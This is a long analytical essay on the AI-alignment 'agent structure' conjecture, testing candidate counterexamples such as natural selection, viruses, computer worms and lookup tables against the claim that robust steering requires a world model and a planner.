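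The evolution of evolvability is puzzling because, as Loizos Kounios writes in his thesis, "natural selection cannot favour structures for benefits they have not yet produced". He answers that a structure can spread because it helps now, and can then help later because the future resembles the past.

These structures are networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Suppose an antelope benefits from longer legs only if its neck is also long enough to reach the water. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, which Watson wrote with other colleagues, describes how selection favours connections between genes that make legs and neck grow together. Once those connections have evolved, a single mutation can lengthen both. A simple neural network learns in the same way, by strengthening the connection between two things that keep occurring together.

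This can greatly reduce the number of useless variants. Ten traits that can each be long or short have 1,024 combinations. If the traits always do best in five matching pairs, and the animal's development has come to link the traits in each pair, only 32 combinations remain. Some of these may never have existed before, so the lineage can produce plausible new forms as well as old ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris et al., 2017) compares this to a learner that copes well with new examples. A lineage can also over-fit, becoming good only at producing forms that suited past surroundings. The paper's analysis suggests that noisy surroundings and a fitness penalty for each connection between genes make over-fitting less likely.

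Biologists disagree about how important this mechanism is. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016), in *Evolution and Learning*, responded to Watson and Szathmáry by pointing to mutation itself, particularly the physical joining of genes that are used together. Iacovacci treats Watson and Szathmáry's proposal as an extension of the Bayesian analogy, which he thinks leaves out drift and the other non-adaptive processes that cause most molecular change.

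If Watson and Szathmáry are right, a lineage comes closer to containing a world model than the example of the white hares suggested, because the links between genes amount to an assumption about which traits will be useful together in forms that have never existed. But this assumption affects only which variants appear. Nothing in the lineage predicts how well a particular variant will do, so that still depends on whether the antelopes that have it live or die. If the antelopes moved to a place where long legs and short necks were best, the linked development of legs and necks would make that combination harder to produce.

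### Trials in the world and trials in a model

Jermyn also thought that natural selection "kind of" has a planner, though a "super myopic" one. It certainly searches, in that it tries many possibilities and keeps the better ones. But it is hard to call it a planner, because it tries them in the world rather than in a model.

Natural selection works like an engineer who chooses between a hundred bridge designs by building them all, driving lorries over them, and keeping the one that stays up longest. This method takes many lorries but no theory of bridges. An engineer could instead calculate the load each design will bear and build only the best, but natural selection doesn't use that method.

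Daniel Dennett made this distinction in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Darwinian creatures are born with fixed designs, and natural selection eliminates the bad ones. His Popperian creatures try out possible actions in an inner model of their surroundings and discard the worst before acting. He named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said this lets our hypotheses die instead of us. By this test, natural selection is not a planner, though it has produced creatures that plan.

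One could reply that Wentworth's definition of a planner doesn't mention where the trials take place, and that selection can serve a fairly broad range of goals. By choosing which dogs to mate, for example, breeders produced dachshunds to follow badgers underground and greyhounds to chase hares.

But Wentworth also requires a Markov blanket separating the search from the rest of the world, and natural selection has none. Whether a rabbit leaves descendants depends on the frost, the foxes and the farmer's gun. These directly affect the search at every step, so there is no separate component that receives a problem and returns a solution. In this respect selection is like the engineer's use of lorries, where the boundary would have to include the river, rather than her calculations, where it could be drawn around her desk.

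Trying things in the world also limits how many steps ahead a search can reach. Lenski estimates that each of his populations has had billions of mutations. An *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, each of which could change to any of three others, so there are about 14 million possible single-letter changes. A billion mutations would be enough to try each one about 70 times. But there are nearly 100 trillion possible pairs of changes, and a billion trials would cover only about one in 100,000 of them. Selection can therefore search single changes thoroughly, but it can find most two-step improvements only if the first change survives until the second occurs.

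### Losing now to gain later

Planners often accept a loss because it leads to something better. The host might pay for a guest's taxi to a more distant airport because only that airport has a flight to Lisbon. Natural selection can't do this, as one of Iacovacci's formulas shows. If the surroundings stay the same and offspring are copies of their parents apart from mutations, average fitness changes in each generation by

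$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar{w}}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(w)$ measures how much fitness varies between individuals. $\tau$ is the average effect of new mutations on the offspring of a given type, and the second term averages it over the population, giving more weight to types with more offspring. The first term is the contribution of selection, which can't be negative. Average fitness falls only when the effect of harmful mutations is larger than that contribution. Selection always makes those mutations rarer, even if one of them is the first step towards something much better. A variant that leaves 1% fewer offspring loses half its share about every 69 generations.

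A helpful variant can disappear too. Suppose two variants each make up 1% of an asexual population, one with a 2% advantage over the ordinary type and the other with a 10% advantage. After 96 generations, the better variant has almost taken over, and the other has fallen to about 0.07%. If a valuable new ability could evolve only from the weaker variant, it is now much less likely to evolve.

Something like this probably delayed citrate use in Lenski's experiment. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues inserted the first mutation needed for citrate use into bacteria from different stages and measured how well they competed. The mutation gave an advantage of about 2% in the strain where it had originally appeared, and perhaps 1% in the original ancestor, though that was barely detectable. Early in the experiment, bacteria with mutations that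 improved growth on glucose would have outcompeted bacteria with such a small advantage. In 11 of 23 strains from later in the population's history, the mutation was harmful, and in five it reduced fitness by more than 20%. The population had acquired other mutations that were useful at the time but made this first step toward citrate use harmful. Later mutations happened to remove that obstacle, and by then there was also less competition from other improvements.

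Leon and colleagues describe such paths as "short-sighted". A planner that knew about the citrate might have avoided the mutations that got in the way. The bacteria evolved to use the citrate anyway, but in only one of twelve flasks.

Populations can also cross a gap by chance. The share of a variant varies randomly from one generation to the next because some individuals are lucky, and biologists call this drift. In a small population, a slightly harmful variant can drift all the way to 100%. A standard formula from population genetics gives the probability that this happens to a single new mutant in an asexual population of size $N$, where $s$ is the fraction by which the mutation reduces fitness:

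$$\frac{e^{2s}-1}{e^{2Ns}-1}$$

When $s$ is 0.01, the probability is about one in 316 for a population of 100, but about one in 24 billion for a population of 1,000. A large population can still acquire the second, helpful mutation, because new mutations keep recreating the harmful variant. A few carriers are usually present, and one of them may acquire the second mutation before its line dies out.

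So natural selection can sometimes lead to an improvement that requires a temporary loss of fitness. But drift is just as likely to carry a population into a loss that leads to no improvement, whereas the host pays for the taxi because she expects the flight to be there.

### Treating selection as an agent

Biologists still often describe natural selection as a designer with purposes. Dennett defended this habit, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the designer thinks. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will then get all the food, but neither the chick nor anything else needs to know this. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" and thought they were indispensable for explaining how organisms work.

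Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, is more cautious. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce from treating natural selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature", choosing between variants. He thinks treating an organism as an agent can be justified when its parts work together towards a single end, as most of the parts of a rabbit do. He is much more doubtful about treating natural selection as one.

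Selection doesn't always raise average fitness, which would be the obvious goal to give it if it were an agent. Average fitness can fail to rise when the success of a type depends on what the others are doing. In a wood where every tree is short, a slightly taller one gets more light and leaves more seedlings, so selection favours taller trees at every stage. After many generations, all the trees are tall, none gets more light than before, and each has used a great deal of energy to grow its trunk. An agent trying to help the trees would have kept them short.

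Dennett and Okasha disagree less about the conjecture than one might expect. Dennett's defence is a behavioural claim about how well we can explain organisms by speaking as if somebody had designed them. Even if it is useful to call natural selection an agent, that doesn't show that it contains a world model or a planner.

### The robot factory

Flint's robot factory starts with selection and later searches for designs using a trained predictor, which gives it both a world model and a planner. This lets us compare the two approaches directly.

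Suppose each design combines 20 yes-or-no features, which allows just over a million designs, and the factory can build 100 robots a day. Trying every design would take about 29 years. A predictor that takes a thousandth of a second per design could rate them all in under 18 minutes, once it had enough video to learn from.

The predictor's advantage is smaller if each feature helps or harms on its own. The factory can then test all 20 single changes every day, with five robots for each, and keep the best one. If the tests are accurate, it will reach the best design within 20 days without predicting anything. The predictor matters most when two changes are useful together but harmful separately. Selection tends to get stuck there, while a search through predictions can get past the bad intermediate designs without building them.

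A predictor can also be wrong, especially about designs unlike any it has seen. Searching for the highest rating makes this worse, because the search tends to find designs the predictor overrates. The factory would still have to test its choices in the world. Selection among real robots is slower, but it depends on how much each robot actually collects, so a robot that collects nothing can't be mistaken for a good one.

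How much time a predictor saves therefore depends on the problem. Midler and Vazquez (2026) point out that evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-performing neural networks with random changes, can learn complex tasks about as well as backpropagation, the usual way of training them.

Flint's example makes it plausible that pressure for speed will often produce a world model and a planner. It doesn't show that steering requires them, because the slower factory also ends up with good robots, and the conjecture's premise doesn't set a deadline. A defender could add a deadline, but it would be hard to choose. In any species, a variant with a 10% advantage needs 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population. That is around 2,400 years for elephants, which have a generation time of about 25 years, and about two weeks for the bacteria in Lenski's flasks.

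## Whether a model in the system's history counts

The Slammer worm had neither a world model nor a planner, but whoever wrote it presumably had both. Natural selection produced the influenza virus, and it is much less clear that natural selection has either. Whether these two cases count against the conjecture may therefore depend on whether we consider only the system or also what made it.

In Garrabrant's longer version of the question, from 2019, there must be agent-like architecture in a program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention if the program behaves like an agent. This version is weaker than Wentworth's conjecture, since a system can satisfy it without containing a model or a planner.

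### Where a giant table comes from

Garrabrant added the other two places because of the giant look-up table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. With one yes-or-no observation per step, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, for the hundredth step alone. If each row were stored in a single carbon atom, the rows for the hundredth step would weigh about 25 tonnes, and those for the two-hundredth would weigh about 16,000 times as much as the Sun.

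Nobody could build such a table, but it is still a problem in principle, because it would do everything an agent does without containing a model or a planner.

Garrabrant replied that something has to produce the table. A table for just nine yes-or-no observations has 1,022 rows. If each row can hold either of two actions, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to fill it in, nearly all of them useless. Someone who wanted a table that gets ten guests to a restaurant could fill in each row by working out what each action would lead to, but that takes a model and a planner. A very short program could instead print every possible table, but someone would then have to find a good one, which might also take a model and a planner. This is why Garrabrant included the process that brings a program to our attention.

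He merely suggested that agent-like architecture might be the only way to get a good table. One could also test random tables in the world, keep the best, alter them slightly and test again. This would be extremely slow for all but very small tables, but it requires no prediction.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about consciousness in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). He imagined a table that reproduces everything a person would say, including her philosophy papers about consciousness. Even a table of all conversations with twenty remarks of ten words each, in an 850-word vocabulary, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. He then asked how anything so improbable could have come about. If somebody calculated the table from a description of a brain, it resembles a mobile phone, which can produce talk about consciousness because a person is at the other end. If somebody picked it out of an enormous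 bin of tables, the person who picked it is at the other end. Yudkowsky answered that if a philosopher insists the table came out of the bin by pure chance, the improbability comes from the philosopher, who specified that this should happen.

That last answer would make the history version impossible to refute. Every counterexample is proposed by a person, and people have world models and planners. If that were enough to satisfy the conjecture, the virus would fail as a counterexample simply because Flint mentioned it. So the process that brings a system to our attention should count only if it helps explain why the system steers.

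*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. If a plumber went through a heap of rocks until she found one that fitted, her search explains the fit, whereas nothing agent-like explains it if the rock just rolled there. The virus is like the rock that rolled, because it would have infected Lisbon even if nobody had used it as an example.

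### Excluding tables without looking at their history

The table doesn't force anyone to accept the history version, because there are two other ways to exclude it. One is Altair's cap on the length of a policy's description. Alfred Harwood worked out how tight the cap has to be in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He counts a program as a look-up table if it stores some representation of every input and its output, and searches through them for the right one. The program can abbreviate its entries, giving the shortest codes to the commonest ones, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. The shortest possible table then has a length in bits of

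$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{m}{n_i}$$

where $m$ is the total number of entries, counting inputs and outputs, and $n_i$ is the number of times the $i$-th distinct entry appears.

In Harwood's example, a program a million bits long seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever string it receives. If all the inputs and outputs are different, 31,500 correct answers would require a lookup table with 63,000 distinct entries. Each entry needs a code of about 16 bits, so the table would take slightly more than a million bits. Once the program has given that many correct answers, we know it isn't a lookup table.

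A policy with only two actions needs a little more testing, because repeated outputs take up less space. Suppose it chooses each action equally often. A table covering every sequence of 16 yes-or-no observations has 65,536 rows and takes at least 1.25 million bits, so a million-bit program that handles them all isn't a table in Harwood's sense. A smaller table could leave out the inputs and list only the actions in a fixed order, at one bit each. It could cover every sequence of 19 observations within a million bits, but not every sequence of 20.

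The result excludes only tables. A program too short to be a table might still compute the wrong function, and, like a thermostat, it could do so without a model or a planner. Commenters on Harwood's post also pointed out that most real programs combine tables with calculation. For example, a program could square the last digit of any number by finding the digit and then looking up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as computing the function, because finding the last digit captures something about how the function works. One commenter thought that which algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than whether it is a table. That seems right for the conjecture, since most of the systems that might refute it aren't tables.

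A short rule can replace much of a lookup table without representing the facts that make it a good rule. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) discuss someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. They consider a table unworkable because it would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays, timing and goals, and they conclude that whatever makes the choice must represent facts such as that rain makes walking less attractive. But the rule "take the bus if it's raining" also replaces a great many entries, and it doesn't represent what rain does to a bag of books.

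The other way to exclude tables is to test policies in a wider range of surroundings. Altair notes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that any finite table may fail in surroundings it has no rows for, while something with agent structure might cope. For example, a table made for parties in Lisbon has no rows for parties in Porto. Somebody could add those rows, so either the range has to keep growing or the table's size has to be capped as well.

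Neither method excludes a computer worm. Slammer was only 3,008 bits long, and it worked on tens of thousands of machines its author had never seen. To survive cases like this, the conjecture must rely more on its history version than it does with tables.

### How improbable is an exploit?

A commenter under Wentworth's post defended the conjecture against Flint's counterexample, a computer that waits 24 hours and then attacks other machines. Almost none of the states that a computer could start in contain a working exploit or a script to launch it. The commenter argued that a starting state that has both is likely only if the account includes Flint, who wrote the program and has a world model.

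This follows a suggestion by Wentworth, who told Flint that one might exclude some supposed counterexamples by showing that they are unlikely to arise spontaneously in a large system. But Wentworth was thinking of counterexamples that work only under very specific conditions, whereas a good exploit works on any machine with the flaw.

Flint replied that almost none of the possible states of a lump of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen contain a programmer either. An exploit is also much simpler than a person, so a computer with an exploit on it is more likely to form by chance than one with a hostile programmer sitting at it.

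Rough figures support him. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take about six billion bits to write down. Even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, those bits would be about two thousand times the length of Slammer. Producing a programmer also takes an upbringing and some training.

The conjecture is about how likely a system is to contain a model and a planner, given that it steers robustly, whereas the commenter's argument is about how likely an exploit is to exist in the first place. Suppose chance puts a working exploit on one computer in a billion and a programmer in front of one in a trillion, and that both steer equally well. Exploits would then make up 99.9% of the systems that steer. If we ignored exploits only because they are rare, we would also have to ignore programmers, who are rarer.

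The commenter could answer that computers and people don't form by chance, and that we should consider only what the world actually produces. When a computer has an exploit on it, the exploit nearly always came from a person. This is a better argument, but it shows only that an exploit very probably has a planner somewhere in its past, not that it contains one. A single programmer can write dozens of exploits, so systems without a planner could easily outnumber those with one. The defence therefore supports the history version but not Wentworth's conjecture.

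### Following the histories back

Flint's reply is also a problem for the history version. If we have to include the programmer to explain an improbable exploit, we also have to explain the programmer, who is even more improbable. Her parents and teachers partly explain her, but natural selection had to produce people first.

The pathogen's history leads more directly to natural selection. No one designed influenza or any other virus, apart from those that people have altered in laboratories, although Flint expected somebody to say that a consequentialist must have built the pathogen. So if a model in the system's history counts, the answer depends on whether natural selection has agent-like architecture.

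If a model in the system's history counts, then everything that evolved has agent-like architecture in its history, including daisies and slugs, and so does everything that people make, including teaspoons. A slug steers very little, but it satisfies the history version as well as the host in Leeds does. Once we know that something is alive, or that a living thing made it, we learn nothing more about where its architecture is by finding out that it also steers distant parts of the world.

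The claim would still have some content, because it would imply that nothing steers robustly unless life, or something like it, is in its past. If astronomers found that something was holding a distant planet's atmosphere at an unusual composition despite large disturbances, they could infer that it came from evolution or a designer. They would then know something about its origin but be no closer to knowing how it works.

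Natural selection seems more likely to lack agent-like architecture than to have it, at least by Wentworth's definitions, because it tests variants in the world instead of predicting how they will do, and no boundary separates its search from its surroundings. If it does lack that architecture, the pathogen is a counterexample to the history version. A wider definition could include selection, but the claim would then give very little information about any particular organism.

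Influenza's history contains planners, such as the farmers who kept pigs and ducks together and the passengers who carried the virus between continents, but none of them was trying to spread influenza. If any planner in the past were enough, almost everything on Earth would qualify, so a defender who appeals to history needs to say which planners count.

### Counting only makers who aimed at the effect

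The natural restriction is to count a maker only if it aimed at the effect. Flint's programmer wanted to take over other computers, predicted that her program would do it, and wrote the program for that reason. Nobody aimed to cause the epidemic in Lisbon. On this view, the exploit is no longer a counterexample, but the pathogen still is.

Kenton and colleagues offer a test that seems to make this distinction precise. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already installed there won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much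 of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Flint's computer passes in the same way, because if the flaw had been in a different part of Linux, the programmer would have written a different attack. The pathogen seems to pass too, because if people's throat cells had different surface proteins, selection would have favoured viruses that could attach to those. Selection can't be aware of such a change, but Kenton and colleagues allow a system to become aware of one through repeated trials, and selection involves many of them. So their test doesn't distinguish programmers from natural selection. Passing it also isn't evidence that either has a planner, because the test concerns whether a process would adapt, not how it is organised inside.

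The two cases differ in whether the maker represented the effect beforehand, and even a human maker may not have done so. In 1988, a student called Robert Morris released a worm that brought thousands of computers to a halt because it copied itself onto the same machines far more often than he had expected. He had a world model and a planner, but he hadn't aimed at that result. If the result counts as robust steering, the worm is a counterexample even on the restricted view. The restricted view would cover a worm that stopped the same machines because its author wanted it to, even if the two programs were identical.

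The myxoma virus raises the same problem. The scientists who released it in Australia meant it to kill rabbits, so their planning helps explain the deaths there. But the virus had already killed European rabbits in a laboratory in Montevideo in 1896, before anyone had thought of using it for that purpose. Under the restricted history version, the virus is a counterexample in Montevideo but not in Australia, even though nothing inside it had changed.

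### What the history version can't be used for

Both examples show that the history version isn't about what the system contains, which is what many people working on the problem care about. If the architecture can be in the system's past, the bound that Dovetail hopes to derive from its performance applies to the system and its history together, and the system's own share could be zero.

The history version is a particular problem with trained neural networks. People designed and trained the Sokoban network, so it satisfied this version before anybody examined its internals. If a planner in its past had been enough, researchers would have had no reason to alter its memory to redirect its boxes.

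Harwood explains in the discussion of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* why present structure matters even when two programs have behaved identically so far. If there are more possible inputs than a finite table can hold, the table will give a different answer for some inputs from a program that computes the function. Knowing which of the two we have helps us better predict what it will do in untested situations.

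A maker's planning affects such situations only if the maker foresaw them or can still step in. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning this way. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if the environment changed, but they generally don't count the finished policy as one because it is frozen. If Flint's programmer is still watching her computer when somebody patches the flaw, she can look for another, and it makes sense to treat her and the computer as one system that contains a planner. If she has lost interest by then, the patch ends the attack.

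## What a convincing disproof would need to show

Critics have offered bombs, viruses, worms and natural selection as counterexamples, but each time a defender could answer that the case doesn't quite count. Some of those answers were fair and others looked like excuses. To tell them apart, we need a standard for what would disprove the conjecture, and Wentworth set one out in his post before Flint suggested any of these cases.

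### Why a disproof has to do more

Anyone who wants to prove or disprove the conjecture first has to make it precise by choosing a mathematical framework for the system and its surroundings. Wentworth lets a proof use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world. A disproof has to show that the conjecture fails in all of them, because a failure in one may only mean that it was the wrong framework.

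The bad disproof Wentworth most expects uses Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about computer programs. It shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "Lisbon". A critic might model the system and its surroundings as arbitrary programs, apply the theorem, and declare the conjecture false. Wentworth replies that real agents and surroundings aren't arbitrary programs, and that the critic would have to word the conjecture in a rather specific way for the theorem to apply.

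A further problem is that Rice's theorem limits what we can find out, not what is true. Every program that prints "Lisbon" prints an L, even though no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will print "Lisbon". Similarly, every robust steerer could contain a planner even if we had no general way to identify robust steerers.

Wentworth's example of a negative result that generalizes is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a particular formal system for arithmetic is consistent, some true statements can't be proved in it. One of these statements can be added as a new axiom, but the same argument then produces another unprovable statement for the enlarged system. The argument works for any consistent system that can express enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. (Wentworth thought the original system was Peano arithmetic. It was based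 on *Principia Mathematica*, but his point is that the choice between them makes no difference.) A disproof of the conjecture as good as Gödel's would provide a way to construct a new counterexample each time the conjecture was revised to avoid the last one.

Wentworth is just as strict about the surroundings, which must have realistic structure, such as a limit on how fast information travels and physical laws that are the same everywhere. Suppose a doctor wants to learn which combinations of twenty symptoms indicate a disease. There are just over a million combinations, and if the right diagnosis for each has nothing to do with the others, studying half of them reveals nothing about the rest. Real symptoms follow patterns, and an argument that ignored them would wrongly imply that nobody can learn medicine. In a world without patterns a planner would be useless, so it would hardly matter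 that successful systems lacked one.

A result by Nayebi shows how easily a negative finding can depend on which choices the framework offers the system. Suppose a robot bets on whether a lift will come, and makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. We can't recover its prediction from that bet. Nayebi proved that we may still be unable to recover it even if we see the best bet on every possible yes-or-no question about the future. But we can recover it if we also let the robot choose between betting on the lift and entering a lottery with known odds. If there are ten lotteries, with odds of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a robot that expects the lift 60% of the time will prefer the lift to six of them, and one that expects it 90% of the time will prefer the lift to nine.

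A physical counterexample, such as a virus, avoids much of this trouble. A virus lives in the real world, so its surroundings can't be called unrealistic, and Wentworth agrees that it would at least not depend on the details of a framework. He also accepts that one such case could be enough in principle, unless it only showed that the claim was missing a condition. He wants a disproof to argue that "there isn't anything basically like the claim which is true".

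### How many exceptions it would take

The conjecture is only about what is very probable, so it can be true despite many exceptions. It would still hold if 3% of small steering systems lacked a planner, 0.1% of larger ones did, and the share kept falling towards zero. To disprove it, a critic has to show that the share without a planner stays above some fixed percentage above zero, however large the systems are or however hard they steer.

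That depends on which systems we count. Suppose we write programs by tossing a coin for each bit, on a computer that ignores everything after the end of a working program. If the shortest program that reaches the target without a planner is $b$ bits long, then one in $2^b$ of all longer strings begins with it. If the shortest program with a planner is $a$ bits long, one in $2^a$ begins with that. Counting only these two, the programs without a planner outnumber the others by a factor of

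$$2^{a-b}$$

however long the strings are. If the planner adds just 20 bits, that is about a million to one. Larger programs do nothing to help the conjecture on this count, though harder targets might, because some may have no short solution without a planner.

Real systems come from evolution, training and programming, not coin tosses, and nobody has said what probabilities the conjecture should use for those processes. Until somebody does, nobody can prove the critic's claim that the exceptions stay common or the defender's claim that they become rare.

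### When a repair is legitimate

A defender can also keep adding conditions, as Wentworth allows, but without some discipline this would make the conjecture impossible to refute.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, examined the same problem in mathematics. His example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

$$V - E + F = 2$$

where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which fits. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and the formula gives 4.

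One response is to abandon the conjecture. Another is to insist that a hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that narrowing a conjecture in this way could eventually leave only the tautology that the formula holds for all the solids for which it holds. Banning every solid with a hole would also exclude some that obey the formula. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled right through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, which satisfies the formula.

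A better response is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks, and make that step a condition of the theorem. We can try this on the informal argument for the conjecture. It began with the claim that a robust steerer has to respond to many unforeseen disturbances, and ended with the claim that working out those responses takes a world model and a planner.

The bomb and the worm are counterexamples to the opening claim, since neither responds to disturbances. We could limit the conjecture to systems that steer by responding to what happens. That limit is nearly the same as requiring actions to fit the situation, and it still leaves much to prove.

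Natural selection is a counterexample to the final claim, that a system needs a world model and a planner to work out its responses, because it works them out by testing them in the world. If we make that claim a condition, the conjecture becomes "any system that needs a world model and a planner to work out its responses has a world model and a planner", which is trivially true. A defender should therefore worry most about systems that work out new responses in some other way.

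Lakatos later proposed a test for repairs to scientific theories. He called a series of repairs progressive if it predicts surprising new facts and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only explains away what has already gone wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same repair and found no planet.

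The word "robustly" could pass this test. It suggests that if researchers trained many networks and ranked them by how well they coped with unforeseen changes, they would find planners more often near the top. That could easily be false. Dismissing exploits because they rarely appear on a computer by chance predicts nothing about the next exploit. It would also help if defenders stated their conditions before seeing the next candidate.

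### Altair's version in symbols

A negative result is easier to picture in symbols. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* keeps only the policies that are short enough and do well enough across a varied class of surroundings. These surroundings all share one set of possible states, so that we can compare results between them. If $\mathrm{perf}(\pi, t)$ is how well the policy $\pi$ has done by step $t$ across all of them, and $\mathrm{len}(\pi)$ is the length of its description, the policies that survive are

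$$\mathrm{POL}(t,\delta,\ell) = \{\pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t) \ge \mathrm{perf}^*(t) - \delta,\ \ \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le \ell\}$$

Here $\mathrm{perf}^*(t)$ is the ideal performance, $\delta$ the permitted shortfall and $\ell$ the cap on length. Altair measures the shortfall because an absolute pass mark that kept rising would eventually exclude every system. With two possible actions per step, there are only 1,024 ways to act over ten steps, so one of them must be the best.

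The hope is that every surviving policy's degree of agent structure, $s(\pi)$, satisfies

$$s(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t,\delta,\ell), \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty,\ \delta\to 0} \varepsilon(t,\delta,\ell) = 0$$

so that only full agents are left in the end. (The post has $\delta$ going to infinity, which must be a slip, since $\delta$ is a shortfall.)

The clearest negative result would be a compact policy whose performance approaches the ideal while $s$ stays at zero, a possibility Altair already allows for. One such policy would be enough to refute Altair's version, because the inequality has to hold for every surviving policy. Kwa's version is harder to refute in this respect because its wording allows rare exceptions.

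The limit may also depend on the path taken. Suppose planners reach the ideal almost at once, while a trial-and-error policy still falls $1/t$ short of it after $t$ days. If we judge everyone on day 50 and keep tightening the standard, trial and error fails as soon as $\delta$ drops below 0.02, and only the planners pass. If we instead fix $\delta$ at 0.01 and wait, trial and error passes from day 100 onwards. Each side would then be right about one way of taking the limit, and there would be no single answer. Something like this seems to be true of natural selection, which does well if there is no time limit.

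Altair also lists the possibility that agent structure is formally undecidable. If so, no procedure could measure it in every policy, but that wouldn't show that it was absent, just as a program can have a property that is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Any disproof in this style has to be consistent with a small positive result from *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship. The post treats policies as machines with a fixed number of internal states. The environment grows in stages, each adding new starting points and goals, and a policy is more robust if its total score grows faster. A look-up table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on one default action, so it is no more robust than a policy that always takes that action.

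A policy that outgrows every constant policy must choose at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each, so it isn't a table. A machine with finitely many states can do this only if its states form at least two distinct loops. But even a thermostat has two loops, since it can stay in "heater on" or "heater off" for as long as the temperature requires. Having two loops is far from having a planner, which leaves a lot of room for counterexamples.

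### A checklist

Putting these demands together with the earlier cases gives six tests for a counterexample.

1. **It steers something distant into a narrow target region.** The description of the target can be coarse, but it should be one that people far away could check.
2. **It does better than any blind policy.** The evaluation must include situations that call for different actions. Nayebi points out that if one answer is nearly always right, a policy that always gives that answer scores well without distinguishing anything.
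3. **It is robust to unforeseen opposition.** This includes at least some attempts that people devise after seeing how it works.
4. **It is compact.** It must be too small to store a response for every situation it handles.
5. **It has no separable world model or planner.** It isn't enough for a defender to find some regularity in its behaviour, and Richens and colleagues don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. No theorem guarantees separate parts either. Nayebi shows that when tasks fall into separate blocks, a competent agent's memory has to keep the distinctions that matter in each block, but it could keep them all mixed together.
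6. **A planner in its history doesn't explain the steering.** A critic needs this only against the history version.

In the table, "yes" means that the candidate passes the test as a counterexample.

| | Explosive | Fixed strain of virus | Worm such as Slammer | Natural selection | Flint's entangled algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, narrow target | Partly: rubble is narrow, but the blast is local | Yes: most of a distant city catches it | Yes: nearly every vulnerable machine | Partly: distant in time, not in space | Yes, given enough computing time |
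| Better than blind | No: same action everywhere | No: every copy acts alike | No: random addresses | Yes: survival depends on the surroundings | Yes: the plan depends on observations |
| Robust to unforeseen opposition | No: it can't follow a target that moves | No: one vaccine can stop every copy | No: one patch can stop every copy | Partly: a suitable variant must exist in time | Yes, if it runs fast enough |
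| Compact | Yes: one response | Yes: a short genome | Yes: 376 bytes | Unclear: a short rule, but a huge population | Yes: three short steps |
| No separable model or planner | Yes: neither | Yes: neither | Yes: neither | Probably: it tests variants in the world | No: one part draws and scores models |
| Not explained by its history | No: people built it to do this | Yes, unless selection counts as a planner | No: its author presumably meant it to spread | Yes: nobody designed it | No: Flint designed it to plan |

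None of the five passes every test. Natural selection comes closest, because it doesn't clearly fail any. An evolving lineage of influenza belongs in the same category.

This is weak evidence for the conjecture, however, because the tests were developed with these cases in mind. Applying the same tests, unchanged, to a candidate nobody has thought of yet would be a stronger check.

### A system that would pass

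A hypothetical mat of microbes grows around a mountain spring, 20 kilometres upstream of a lake. Midges and mayflies from the lake die near the spring, and ducks that feed on the lake leave droppings there. The mat needs both kinds of insect and the droppings as food, and all three depend on the lake's acidity staying within a narrow range.

The mat can release any combination of twelve chemicals into the stream, which makes 4,096 mixes. While all three kinds of food arrive, it keeps releasing the same mix. When any of them runs short, it switches to a random new mix each week until they all return. The cybernetician Ross Ashby built a machine on much the same principle in the 1940s.

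If one mix in 50 would correct a given disturbance, the mat needs about a year on average to find one. That is fast enough for a large lake that changes slowly, and theNP search works even for pollutants that no microbe has ever encountered. Scattering dead midges around the spring wouldn't fool the mat, because the mayflies and ducks would still be missing. Faking all three could fool it, but could also fool a human warden with three instruments.

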